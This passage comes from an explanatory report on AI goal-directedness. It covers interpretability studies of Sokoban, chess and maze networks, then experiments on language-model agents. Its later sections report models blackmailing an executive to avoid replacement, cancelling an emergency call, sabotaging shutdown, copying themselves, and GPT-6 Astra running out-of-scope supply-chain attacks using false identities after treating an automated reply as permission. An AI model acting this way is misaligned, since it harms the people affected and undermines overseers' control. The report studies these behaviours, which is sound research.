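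A reader objected that a robot made of fixed rules would fail if somebody stood in the hallway. Companies that want machines for unpredictable places will therefore pay for more flexible ones. This is a good reason to expect systems to move somewhat along Grace's spectrum, but it doesn't determine how far companies will go or at what point the systems become dangerous.

### World models in capable agents

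An agent that works towards distant goals in many situations must at least have learned how its environment behaves. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this without assuming any of the four axioms. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. The agent's goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is the allowed rate of failure.

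The proof recovers the agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose a machine starts with probability 0.7 whenever the AI presses a button. We give the AI a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can pull the left lever and then have the machine start at most k times in 100 presses, or pull the right lever and then have it start more than k times. The lever the AI pulls indicates which outcome it is more likely to achieve. If we repeat this with increasing values of k, a competent AI will switch from right to left at about k = 70. We can then infer the machine's probability without examining the AI's internals or testing the machine ourselves.

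Applied to every action, this method yields a world model. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for goals with 51 steps and 0.033 for goals with 501. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the error for 501 steps is at most 0.1. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such model can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for the immediate results of its actions, so the conclusion depends on goals with many steps. The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions and proves the result with goals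 that offer only two alternatives.

This supports one part of the picture in which an AI predicts the results of its plans and then scores them. A general agent must have the information that Karnofsky's `predict` function would supply. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent has a separate part for prediction, or that it uses the information to compare plans before it acts. The information could be spread across many learned responses. The theorem also doesn't show what an agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal.

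The model can also be inaccurate about rare outcomes, where a destructive plan would need it most. If an action has a 0.001 probability of some result, the permitted error for 501 steps is about 0.002, twice the probability itself. A very competent agent can therefore know almost nothing about the chances of rare events, such as the success of a long-shot attempt to seize control.

### Many influences and no single score

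In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner proposed shard theory as an alternative to the view that an AI has a single utility function. Under this theory, reinforcement strengthens the computations that led to a reward in the situation where it arrived. A child who reaches for a glass of juice and enjoys it becomes more likely to reach for juice the next time a glass is in view. Over time, a learner acquires many of these influences, called shards, each active only in some situations. As the learner's world model improves, its shards can also affect its plans, so the child may suggest visiting a grandmother who keeps juice in the fridge.

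An example with invented numbers shows how the factory AI might choose on this theory. One shard, formed by rewards for output, adds 4 points to disabling the off switch and 3 to leaving it alone. Another, formed by training with human supervisors, subtracts 5 points from disabling the switch, but is active only when the AI has a recent message from its owners. Messages arrive during the day, so disabling the switch scores −1, leaving it alone scores 3, and the AI leaves it alone. At night no messages arrive and the second shard is inactive, so disabling the switch scores 4 and the AI disables it.

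One could call these totals a score, and Shah's construction would give a utility function that fits the AI's behaviour. But that function would only list what the AI does by day and by night, while the two shards explain why its behaviour changes. Richard Loosemore described something similar: minds in which many weak constraints together settle a decision.

If shard theory is right, an AI might care about people without a perfect definition of human welfare, because a shard that weighs against harming them could outweigh the others even if it were imprecise. The AI also wouldn't necessarily search for the plan that is most extreme by any single standard. But the protective shard may be too weak, or it may not activate in a situation unlike those in training.

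An AI like this is open to a money pump, because someone could sell it a device for disabling the switch every night and buy it back for less every morning. If the AI could foresee the loss, preventing it would serve both its output shard and its obedience shard. Advocates of shard theory expect an AI that reflects on itself to settle such conflicts by something like bargaining, so that several of its values survive. The bargain could protect the switch at all hours, or it could give the output shard control whenever the owners are away. Shard theory has no formula for how strong each shard will be after a given course of training, so researchers would have to look inside the trained network or test it at night.

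## Decision procedures found inside trained networks

If a company trained the factory AI instead of programming it, the programmers would write the reward, the layout of the network and the rule for adjusting it. Training would then change millions or billions of numbers in the network, called weights, until its behavior produced more reward. No line of code would compare the plan that leaves the off switch alone with the plan that disables it. By contrast, people wrote AlphaZero's tree search, and only the network it uses came from training.

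In one sense, a trained network's weights completely specify its decision procedure, because they determine its output for every input. But you can't tell from reading a million weights whether the network compares plans, follows habits or does something else. Researchers who study the insides of networks look for a shorter description, in terms of things like routes and obstacles, that still predicts what the network will do.

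### Probes and interventions

When a network runs, each layer turns one list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and researchers can record and change every one of them.

A probe is a small separate program trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. Suppose the factory's owners want to know whether the AI's network represents an upcoming inspection. They record its activations on many days, label each day by whether inspectors came the next day, and train a probe to predict the label. A linear probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the sum is high enough. Researchers keep probes this simple because a complicated probe could compute the answer itself, even if the network doesn't represent it. As a check, they train the same kind of probe on the network's raw input, or on a network with random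 weights, and see how much worse it does.

Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. They can set some activations to zero (ablation), add the pattern that the probe learned to recognise, or copy in activations from a run on a different input (activation patching). If adding the pattern for "inspection tomorrow" makes the AI tidy the factory on an ordinary day, the network probably uses that pattern to decide when to tidy.

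### A network that plays Sokoban

The fullest description of a learned planner in this section is of a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They built in no planning algorithm, so the network could learn to plan only through ordinary reinforcement learning. The version that later researchers studied has three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. The network earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

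Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a copy with 1.29 million weights. When the network processed the starting position for six extra steps before its first move, its success rate rose by 4.7 per cent. Even without the extra steps, it often moved in circles before a push that it couldn't undo.

This looks like planning but might come from clever rules of thumb, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a similar network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They counted the network as a planner if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They guessed that it stores two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each fact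 has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never), so a linear probe for either fact that reads the 32 channels at one square needs only 160 weights.

These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. When the network had to wait for five steps, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely. In some levels, the network first represented a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These replacements are the evidence that the network evaluates plans, and they are the weakest part of the case because they are individual examples.

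The interventions are more convincing. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which the player could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. In the third layer, this made the network solve the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts for the player's route and 80.6 per cent for the box's. With patterns of the same size from random probes, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. In the first layer, the box intervention worked in only 56.2 per cent of attempts.

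Taufeeque and colleagues obtained similar results on harder levels, where their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also found that a probe can read information that has little influence on the network's actions. A probe for the player's own movements was fairly accurate, but pushing the activations towards a different movement changed the network's action accordingly only 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.3 per cent for the box probe.

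### How the network builds a route

A probe can find a plan without revealing how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of the network by hand and found that 59 directly hold parts of the plan. They called these path channels. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares on its route and a "right" channel at the next two.

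Small grids of weights, called kernels, pass activity from one channel to another. The same kernel applies at every square of the board, so Taufeeque and colleagues could read part of the algorithm from the weights themselves:

1. Start. Some kernels respond to the colours of boxes, targets and the player, and activate a few path squares beside them.
2. Extend. Other kernels copy this activity one square further in the channel's direction. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Weaker kernels start a turn, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.
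3. Stop. Walls and targets add negative activity, which keeps a route from running through them.
4. Prune. If a route hits a wall, the negative activity spreads back along it through the same kernels that extended it. The route fades, and an alternative can grow from an earlier square.
5. Choose. Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one soon wins.
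6. Act. Further channels work out how the player must walk to push the boxes along their routes. The network then picks out the direction at the player's current square and makes that move. The next picture of the board cancels the step it has just taken.

Some path channels hold moves more than ten steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square, these channels let the network store the later push without the two pushes suppressing each other.

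To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the network solved 57.6 per cent fewer levels. The drop was 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and 41.3 per cent for 37 path channels chosen at random. By editing the channels that hold the next action, they could make the network take a different move 99.7 per cent of the time. Edits to the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time. To test the pruning step, they turned the negative activity at dead ends positive, which stopped the route from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-range channels.

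The description also explained a failure and suggested a repair. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and it failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because the activity that represents a route faded as the route got longer. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 sustained the activity, and the network then solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 without more training.

### What the network prefers

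The network loses 0.1 points for each step and usually takes the shortest route, but Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing in the path channels that records length. A short route tends to win because its two ends meet first and it then suppresses the other routes.

They checked this by starting the network with two unfinished routes already in its channels, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose activity was stronger when it reached the target. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

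The learned mechanism matches the reward on ordinary levels but can differ from it on a deliberately unusual one. Here the difference makes the player waste a few steps. In the factory, a rule that happened to match the owners' wishes throughout training could do much more harm, and someone who knew only the reward wouldn't expect the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a working example of a "mesa-optimiser", a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. How well the name fits depends on what counts as such reasoning. Their 2024 paper defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value, and reported, with low confidence, that the network didn't do this. The process described in their later account is closer to that definition, because rival routes compete and the strength of their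 activity works a little like a value, although it isn't an estimate of future reward. A maximiser as in Karnofsky's loop would also score every finished route, which this network doesn't do.

The description is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, which it sometimes does to save walking. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes alters the chosen plan for no reason they could find. Still, four more networks they trained from different random starting points developed the same kinds of path channels and extension kernels, so the algorithm isn't an accident of one training run.

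### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, uses a much larger network, with 109 million weights in 15 layers. Leela normally combines this network with a tree search that people wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network still plays very well on its own.

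"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't, because simple rules of thumb probably aren't enough to solve them. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before it plays the knight's.

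The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so Jenner and colleagues could test one square at a time. They made a small change to the position that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the activations for a single square into a run on the original. In the tenth layer, doing this for the square where the third move would land was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from, for example, 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the square of the first move and the one they had altered, the largest effect for any other square was equivalent to a fall from 50 per cent to about 37.

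The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. The connection is one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, yet in more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero did at least as much damage as lowering a probability from 50 per cent to 18. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

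This shows that the network represents a future move and uses it, but not that it compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

Finding the look-ahead was not enough to predict the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would make if its later layers did nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the move from an earlier layer was right but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. In 97 per cent of them, the part of the network that estimates who will win rated the correct move above the one the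 network chose.

Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers shift towards safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they changed the activations in one late layer to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. The full chess program also finds the right move if its tree search runs for long enough.

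An engineer who found a planner inside the factory AI would face the same difficulty. The planner might already have produced the plan to seize the power supply, and a learned habit of caution might be all that stopped the AI from acting on it. To predict the AI's behaviour, the engineer would also have to understand that habit and when it would fail. The chess result suggests that it could fail when the network is changed slightly or when a search built around the network runs for longer.

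### Competing influences in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network whose training left the goal ambiguous. During training, a piece of cheese always lay in the top right corner region of the maze, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. The researchers then studied what the network did when the cheese could be anywhere.

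The maze-solving network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and went to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes, Mini and colleagues predicted this choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances. These were the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and path distances to the cheese from the square where the routes to the two places separate. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the path distance, so being close to the cheese still had some influence on the network's choice when a wall was in the way.

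The network has 3.5 million weights. About halfway through it, 11 of 128 channels are active at the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from other mazes. The most likely move at the deciding square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the position of the cheese, but also some other information.

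The researchers could also redirect the network by setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value. The network then often went to the corresponding spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't work for every spot, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways that nobody has located.

Shard theory predicts this kind of pattern, with separate influences that gain or lose strength depending on the situation. But the statistics would also fit a single score that adds a term for the cheese to a term for the corner, and the study doesn't settle which description is better. For predicting where the network goes, it matters more that "it wants the cheese" is wrong in many mazes, although nothing during training would have contradicted it.

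### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller commercial models, plans ahead even though it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In their example, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to write the second line word by word without much forethought.

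In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a second network to break a language model's activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyming words were active at the line break, before it started the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and added the ones for another word, and the line ended differently. The same change elsewhere in the poem had no effect. The model therefore chose the last word early and used it in writing the words that led up to it.

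Later studies suggest that this ability is less common than the example implies. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined three families of openly available models in more than ten sizes. Probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But patching those activations showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on them.

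*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter test, under which a model plans a word only if one representation causes both the word and the earlier text that prepares for it. Some models pass in very simple cases, such as writing "an" instead of "a" because "accountant" comes next. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

*What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the upcoming rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. This can be compatible with what Ma and Rui found, because a model may respond to a planned word that researchers insert even if it rarely depends on one of its own. In the stricter study, steering models towards planned words brought out some planning, and more of it in larger models, which is consistent with this explanation.

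Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic have since looked for something more general. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, draws on a theory of the human brain in which people can report and reason with only a small part of their mental activity. According to the summary in Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the paper finds representations in a model's middle layers that the model can report. These would be a natural place to look for plans and goals. But being able to report a representation is different from acting on it, so researchers who found a goal there would still have to show how it leads to an action.

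### From games to systems that could do harm

In the games, researchers knew what to look for. A Sokoban target is a coloured square and a route is a list of directions, so Bush and colleagues could label thousands of examples for their probes by watching the network play. The owners of the factory AI would find it harder to train a probe for "is planning to disable the off switch", because they would need examples, preferably many, of the AI making such a plan. They could create examples in a simulation, but a probe trained on those might fail in the real factory. They also couldn't label examples of a goal that nobody had thought of.

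Larger networks are also harder to analyze. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected 96 channels by hand in a network that performs one task on a small board, and a fifth remained unexplained. The studies of language models cover single words in short texts. None of these studies traces a harmful choice from goal to action in one of the most capable current models.

Taufeeque and colleagues specified a useful part of a decision procedure that nobody wrote, one that a Sokoban-playing network learned in training. Kruel was asking for this kind of specification in his question about Watson. The researchers found it by examining the trained network, not from a theory of what every intelligent agent must do. Their account covers one kind of network trained in one way, and they caution that other designs may learn a different algorithm. To give a similar account of a destructive choice, researchers would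 first need a system that makes one, in conditions where they can repeat the choice and vary the circumstances.

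## Experiments on language-model agents that could do harm

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the model's output as actions and feeds the results back to it. Researchers can put the same agent into an invented company a thousand times, change one sentence in its instructions, and count how often it does something harmful.

### How the agent selects an action

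If the owners of the paperclip factory ran it with a language-model agent, each action would come about like this:

1. The surrounding program assembles a text called the context. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's task, a description of the available commands, and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model gives every possible next token a score. The program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them.
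3. The program adds that token to the context, and the model scores the next one. Recent models usually write a chain of thought first, which is the text of their intermediate reasoning, and then a command.
4. The program recognises the command, runs it and adds the result to the context.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

The rule in step 2 is

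P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i, j runs over all tokens, and T is the "temperature", which the developer sets. Suppose that at some point in its reasoning the agent could write either that it will "leave" the off switch alone, with a score of 4, or that it will "disable" it, with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, it writes "disable" 1.8 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 2 it does so 12 per cent of the time, and at 0.5 only 0.03 per cent, with exactly the same network.

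Unlike Karnofsky's program, this loop has no utility function or list of actions. The agent can attempt anything it can express as a command, and the program picks an action by sampling tokens, not by comparing utility totals. The model may still compare plans, either in writing or inside the network, which is where the Sokoban player's routes were represented.

The chain of thought is part of the procedure, because each token changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. Suppose the agent concludes in 5 per cent of its chains of thought that the off switch threatens production, and then disables the switch nine times in ten. After any other chain of thought, it disables the switch one time in a thousand. The overall probability that it disables the switch is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 4.6 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the rare line of reasoning. An instruction that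 makes this reasoning rarer, or makes it end differently, can almost eliminate the behaviour.

A language-model agent can work toward a goal for hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which agents had to take control of a simulated company network. Nobody had planted a route for them to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and its median run took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. The agents formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, so a system that only picks the next token can carry out a long plan that nobody gave it.

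### How training changes the probabilities

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make some behaviours more likely. In its simplest form, the model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and the training program changes the weights by

η × (R − b) × ∇ log P(attempt | context)

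Here R is the reward for the attempt, b is the average reward for attempts at that task, and η sets the step size. The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes the attempt more likely. The update therefore makes attempts that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely.

Suppose the factory agent's ordinary runs earn 0.5, and one run in ten skips a safety check and earns 1. The average is 0.55, so the shortcut gets a push of +0.45 and the ordinary run a push of −0.05. If this continues, the shortcut becomes the agent's usual behaviour. Only R enters the formula, so a better method that earned 1 would get the same push as the shortcut. The formula also strengthens only behaviours that the model has tried.

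This changes what the model tends to do without anyone writing down a goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act as optimisers.

A goal could still enter the loop in several ways. The user can write it into the prompt, or the model can write a subgoal into its chain of thought and then follow it. Training can leave a tendency in the weights, such as finishing whatever task is open. The surrounding program can also contribute a goal, for example by collecting several plans and running the one that a separate scorer rates highest. An engineer would remove a goal in the prompt by editing the prompt, one in the weights by retraining the model, and one in the surrounding program by rewriting ordinary code. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation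 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether probes can read goal-related information from an agent's activations before and after it reasons. In the paper's behavioural tests, the agent was sensitive to goal-like cues that were irrelevant to its task.

### Blackmail in an invented company

*Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known experiment on harmful choices, tested sixteen models from several developers. Anthropic published it in June 2025. Each model worked as an email agent for a fictional company and had a stated goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the agent that afternoon. Nobody asked the agent to act on either fact. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

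The researchers then separated two pressures on the agent. In some versions the company's plans conflicted with the agent's stated goal, and in others the only pressure was the threat of replacement. Either pressure alone was enough to make some models act harmfully. In control runs with neither, the models behaved properly. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the harmful behaviour but didn't end it.

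One version came close to what this report calls a destructive action. An accident had put the executive's life in danger, and the agent could cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. The researchers called this set-up extremely contrived.

When the company's plans conflict with the agent's goal, blackmail serves the same purpose as disabling the off switch in the factory. But some models also used blackmail when the replacement would have pursued the same goal. An agent that cared only about the stated goal would have had little reason to object, much as Bostrom's self-copying software needn't care about one particular copy. We can't determine from the rates of blackmail whether those models may have had some attachment to their own continued existence or may have continued the story the way similar stories in their training text usually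 go.

### Tests of whether models let themselves be shut down

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested resistance to shutdown more directly. It gave a model a series of maths problems and told it partway through that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being instructed to comply.

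Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* re-examined this result in a similar environment. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. They counted a run as non-compliant if the model looked around the file system first or tried to submit its answers early.

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
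|---|---|
| Solve the problems; no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying with shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

In every failed run of the second condition, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it had to find a way to finish its task or at least save its progress. The researchers therefore changed the instructions to specify which order took priority. They also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. With both clarified versions of the instructions, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in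 500 runs.

This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in that environment, since a model with such a drive should have resisted most when it faced being wiped. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviour. If a model complies in all of 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of non-compliance could still be about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 cases in a million similar situations. Palisade's own follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that its own worked better. BlueDot, which published a one-week replication, suggested testing whether resistance returns when the stakes are higher or when the shutdown looks like a system fault.

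A commenter under the DeepMind post objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. He argued that the model had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, which is the reasoning that makes self-protection an instrumental goal, and had merely given more weight to an explicit order. Developers can't write an order against every harmful means in advance. One of the investigators distinguished a narrow form of this reasoning, tied to the task at hand, from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and said the experiment was no evidence for the general one. The commenter answered that he had been worried about the narrow form all along.

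The commenter seems right about which kind matters for the paperclip argument, because the factory AI disables its off switch to protect 40,000 paperclips and needs no attachment to its own existence. But the DeepMind result also shows that these models were not maximising the number of solved problems, since a single sentence about priorities changed their behaviour completely. The paperclip maximiser would treat such a sentence only as information about its owners.

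Both shutdown studies varied the instructions, whereas *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compared models trained in different ways. It hypothesised that models optimised directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, would pursue instrumental goals more often than models trained on human ratings of their answers. In one example, a model given the task of making money began trying to copy itself. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because commercial models also differ in size, data and safety training. A cleaner test would give copies of one model different amounts of reinforcement learning and put them all in the same situations.

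### Unsanctioned attacks in a simulation

The agents in these studies needed only a few steps to do harm. In September 2026 AISI reported simulations in which doing harm took a much longer series of steps, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results. The agents were taking a security test with a defined scope, and AISI counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack outside that scope. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on.

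| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Astra's methods included using false identities to deceive software developers. AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and no real system was at risk. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't explain every case.

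Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even in runs where it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The requests suggest that Astra represented the limit on its authority in some way. The limit affected what it wrote but didn't reliably prevent the attack.

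A rate of completed attacks combines willingness with ability:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

A difference in skill could produce nearly the gap between Astra and Sol even if both were equally willing to attack. For example, if two models each attempted an attack in 32 per cent of runs, and one succeeded in 90 per cent of its attempts and the other in 20 per cent, they would complete attacks in 28.8 and 6.4 per cent of runs. However, these attempt rates are invented, and AISI reported that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models, as well as completing more attacks.

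By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra respects security boundaries better than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in the company's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results can be correct, because an agent may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary programming but worse in a security test, where it is assigned to break into systems and only some targets are forbidden. A single average rate for both settings would mislead a company about at least one of them.

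### Whether models use their full ability on a goal

A model can do harm in a test without pursuing its goal very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its ability a model applies to a goal it has been given. Their definition is narrower than those of Ngo and of MacDermott and colleagues, because it corrects for what the model is able to do:

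GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

All three results are averages over many runs. Suppose random towers of two blocks average 15 cm, a model that used its full measuring skill would average 18 cm, and the model actually averages 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 cm of a possible 3 cm over random towers. A less capable model can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

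In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was 5 to 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the height. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 measurements is typically off by 0.2 cm. Everitt and colleagues also gave each model the measuring task alone to find out how well it could measure. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building them while random errors and irrelevant text interfered.

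The experiments covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step towards building something than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in much the same order across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

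These models stopped well before further effort became useless, unlike the maximiser that guards its camera against ever less likely threats. But the models are from 2023 to 2025, and Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard they pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so an apparent lack of effort may be the pursuit of another goal. An agent may work much harder at something its training rewarded more than measuring blocks.

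### Whether their preferences are consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether the choices of language models fit a utility function at all. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and required them to answer only "A" or "B". Because the answers vary, they fitted a model in which each outcome's utility is itself random:

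P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. Mazeika and colleagues tested transitivity by drawing sets of three outcomes and looking for cycles of preference. Preferences set by coin tosses would form a cycle in a quarter of these sets, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The rate was below 1 per cent in the largest models. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, and report cases in which a model valued its own existence above human well-being.

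The forced choice gives reason to doubt that conclusion. A model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference, so the test can't detect the gaps that Thornley described. The researchers also present each pair in both orders and combine the answers. A model that always answers "A" then chooses each outcome half the time, so its habit of picking one letter can be mistaken for indifference between the outcomes. That habit alone can't produce a low rate of cycles, though, so the larger models must have some fairly stable ranking.

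The ranking may not guide the model's actions. It is based on stated preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly asked models what they prefer rather than observing what they do. A model trained on human writing could produce a consistent ranking by predicting how a certain kind of person would answer. To connect the ranking to the decision procedure, researchers would have to show that it predicts which commands the model issues as an agent, and that changing the ranking changes those commands.

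### Systematic and erratic failures

If an agent does the wrong thing, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or it may be pursuing nothing in particular. Hägele and colleagues separate the two by running the same model on the same task many times and splitting its error:

error = bias² + variance

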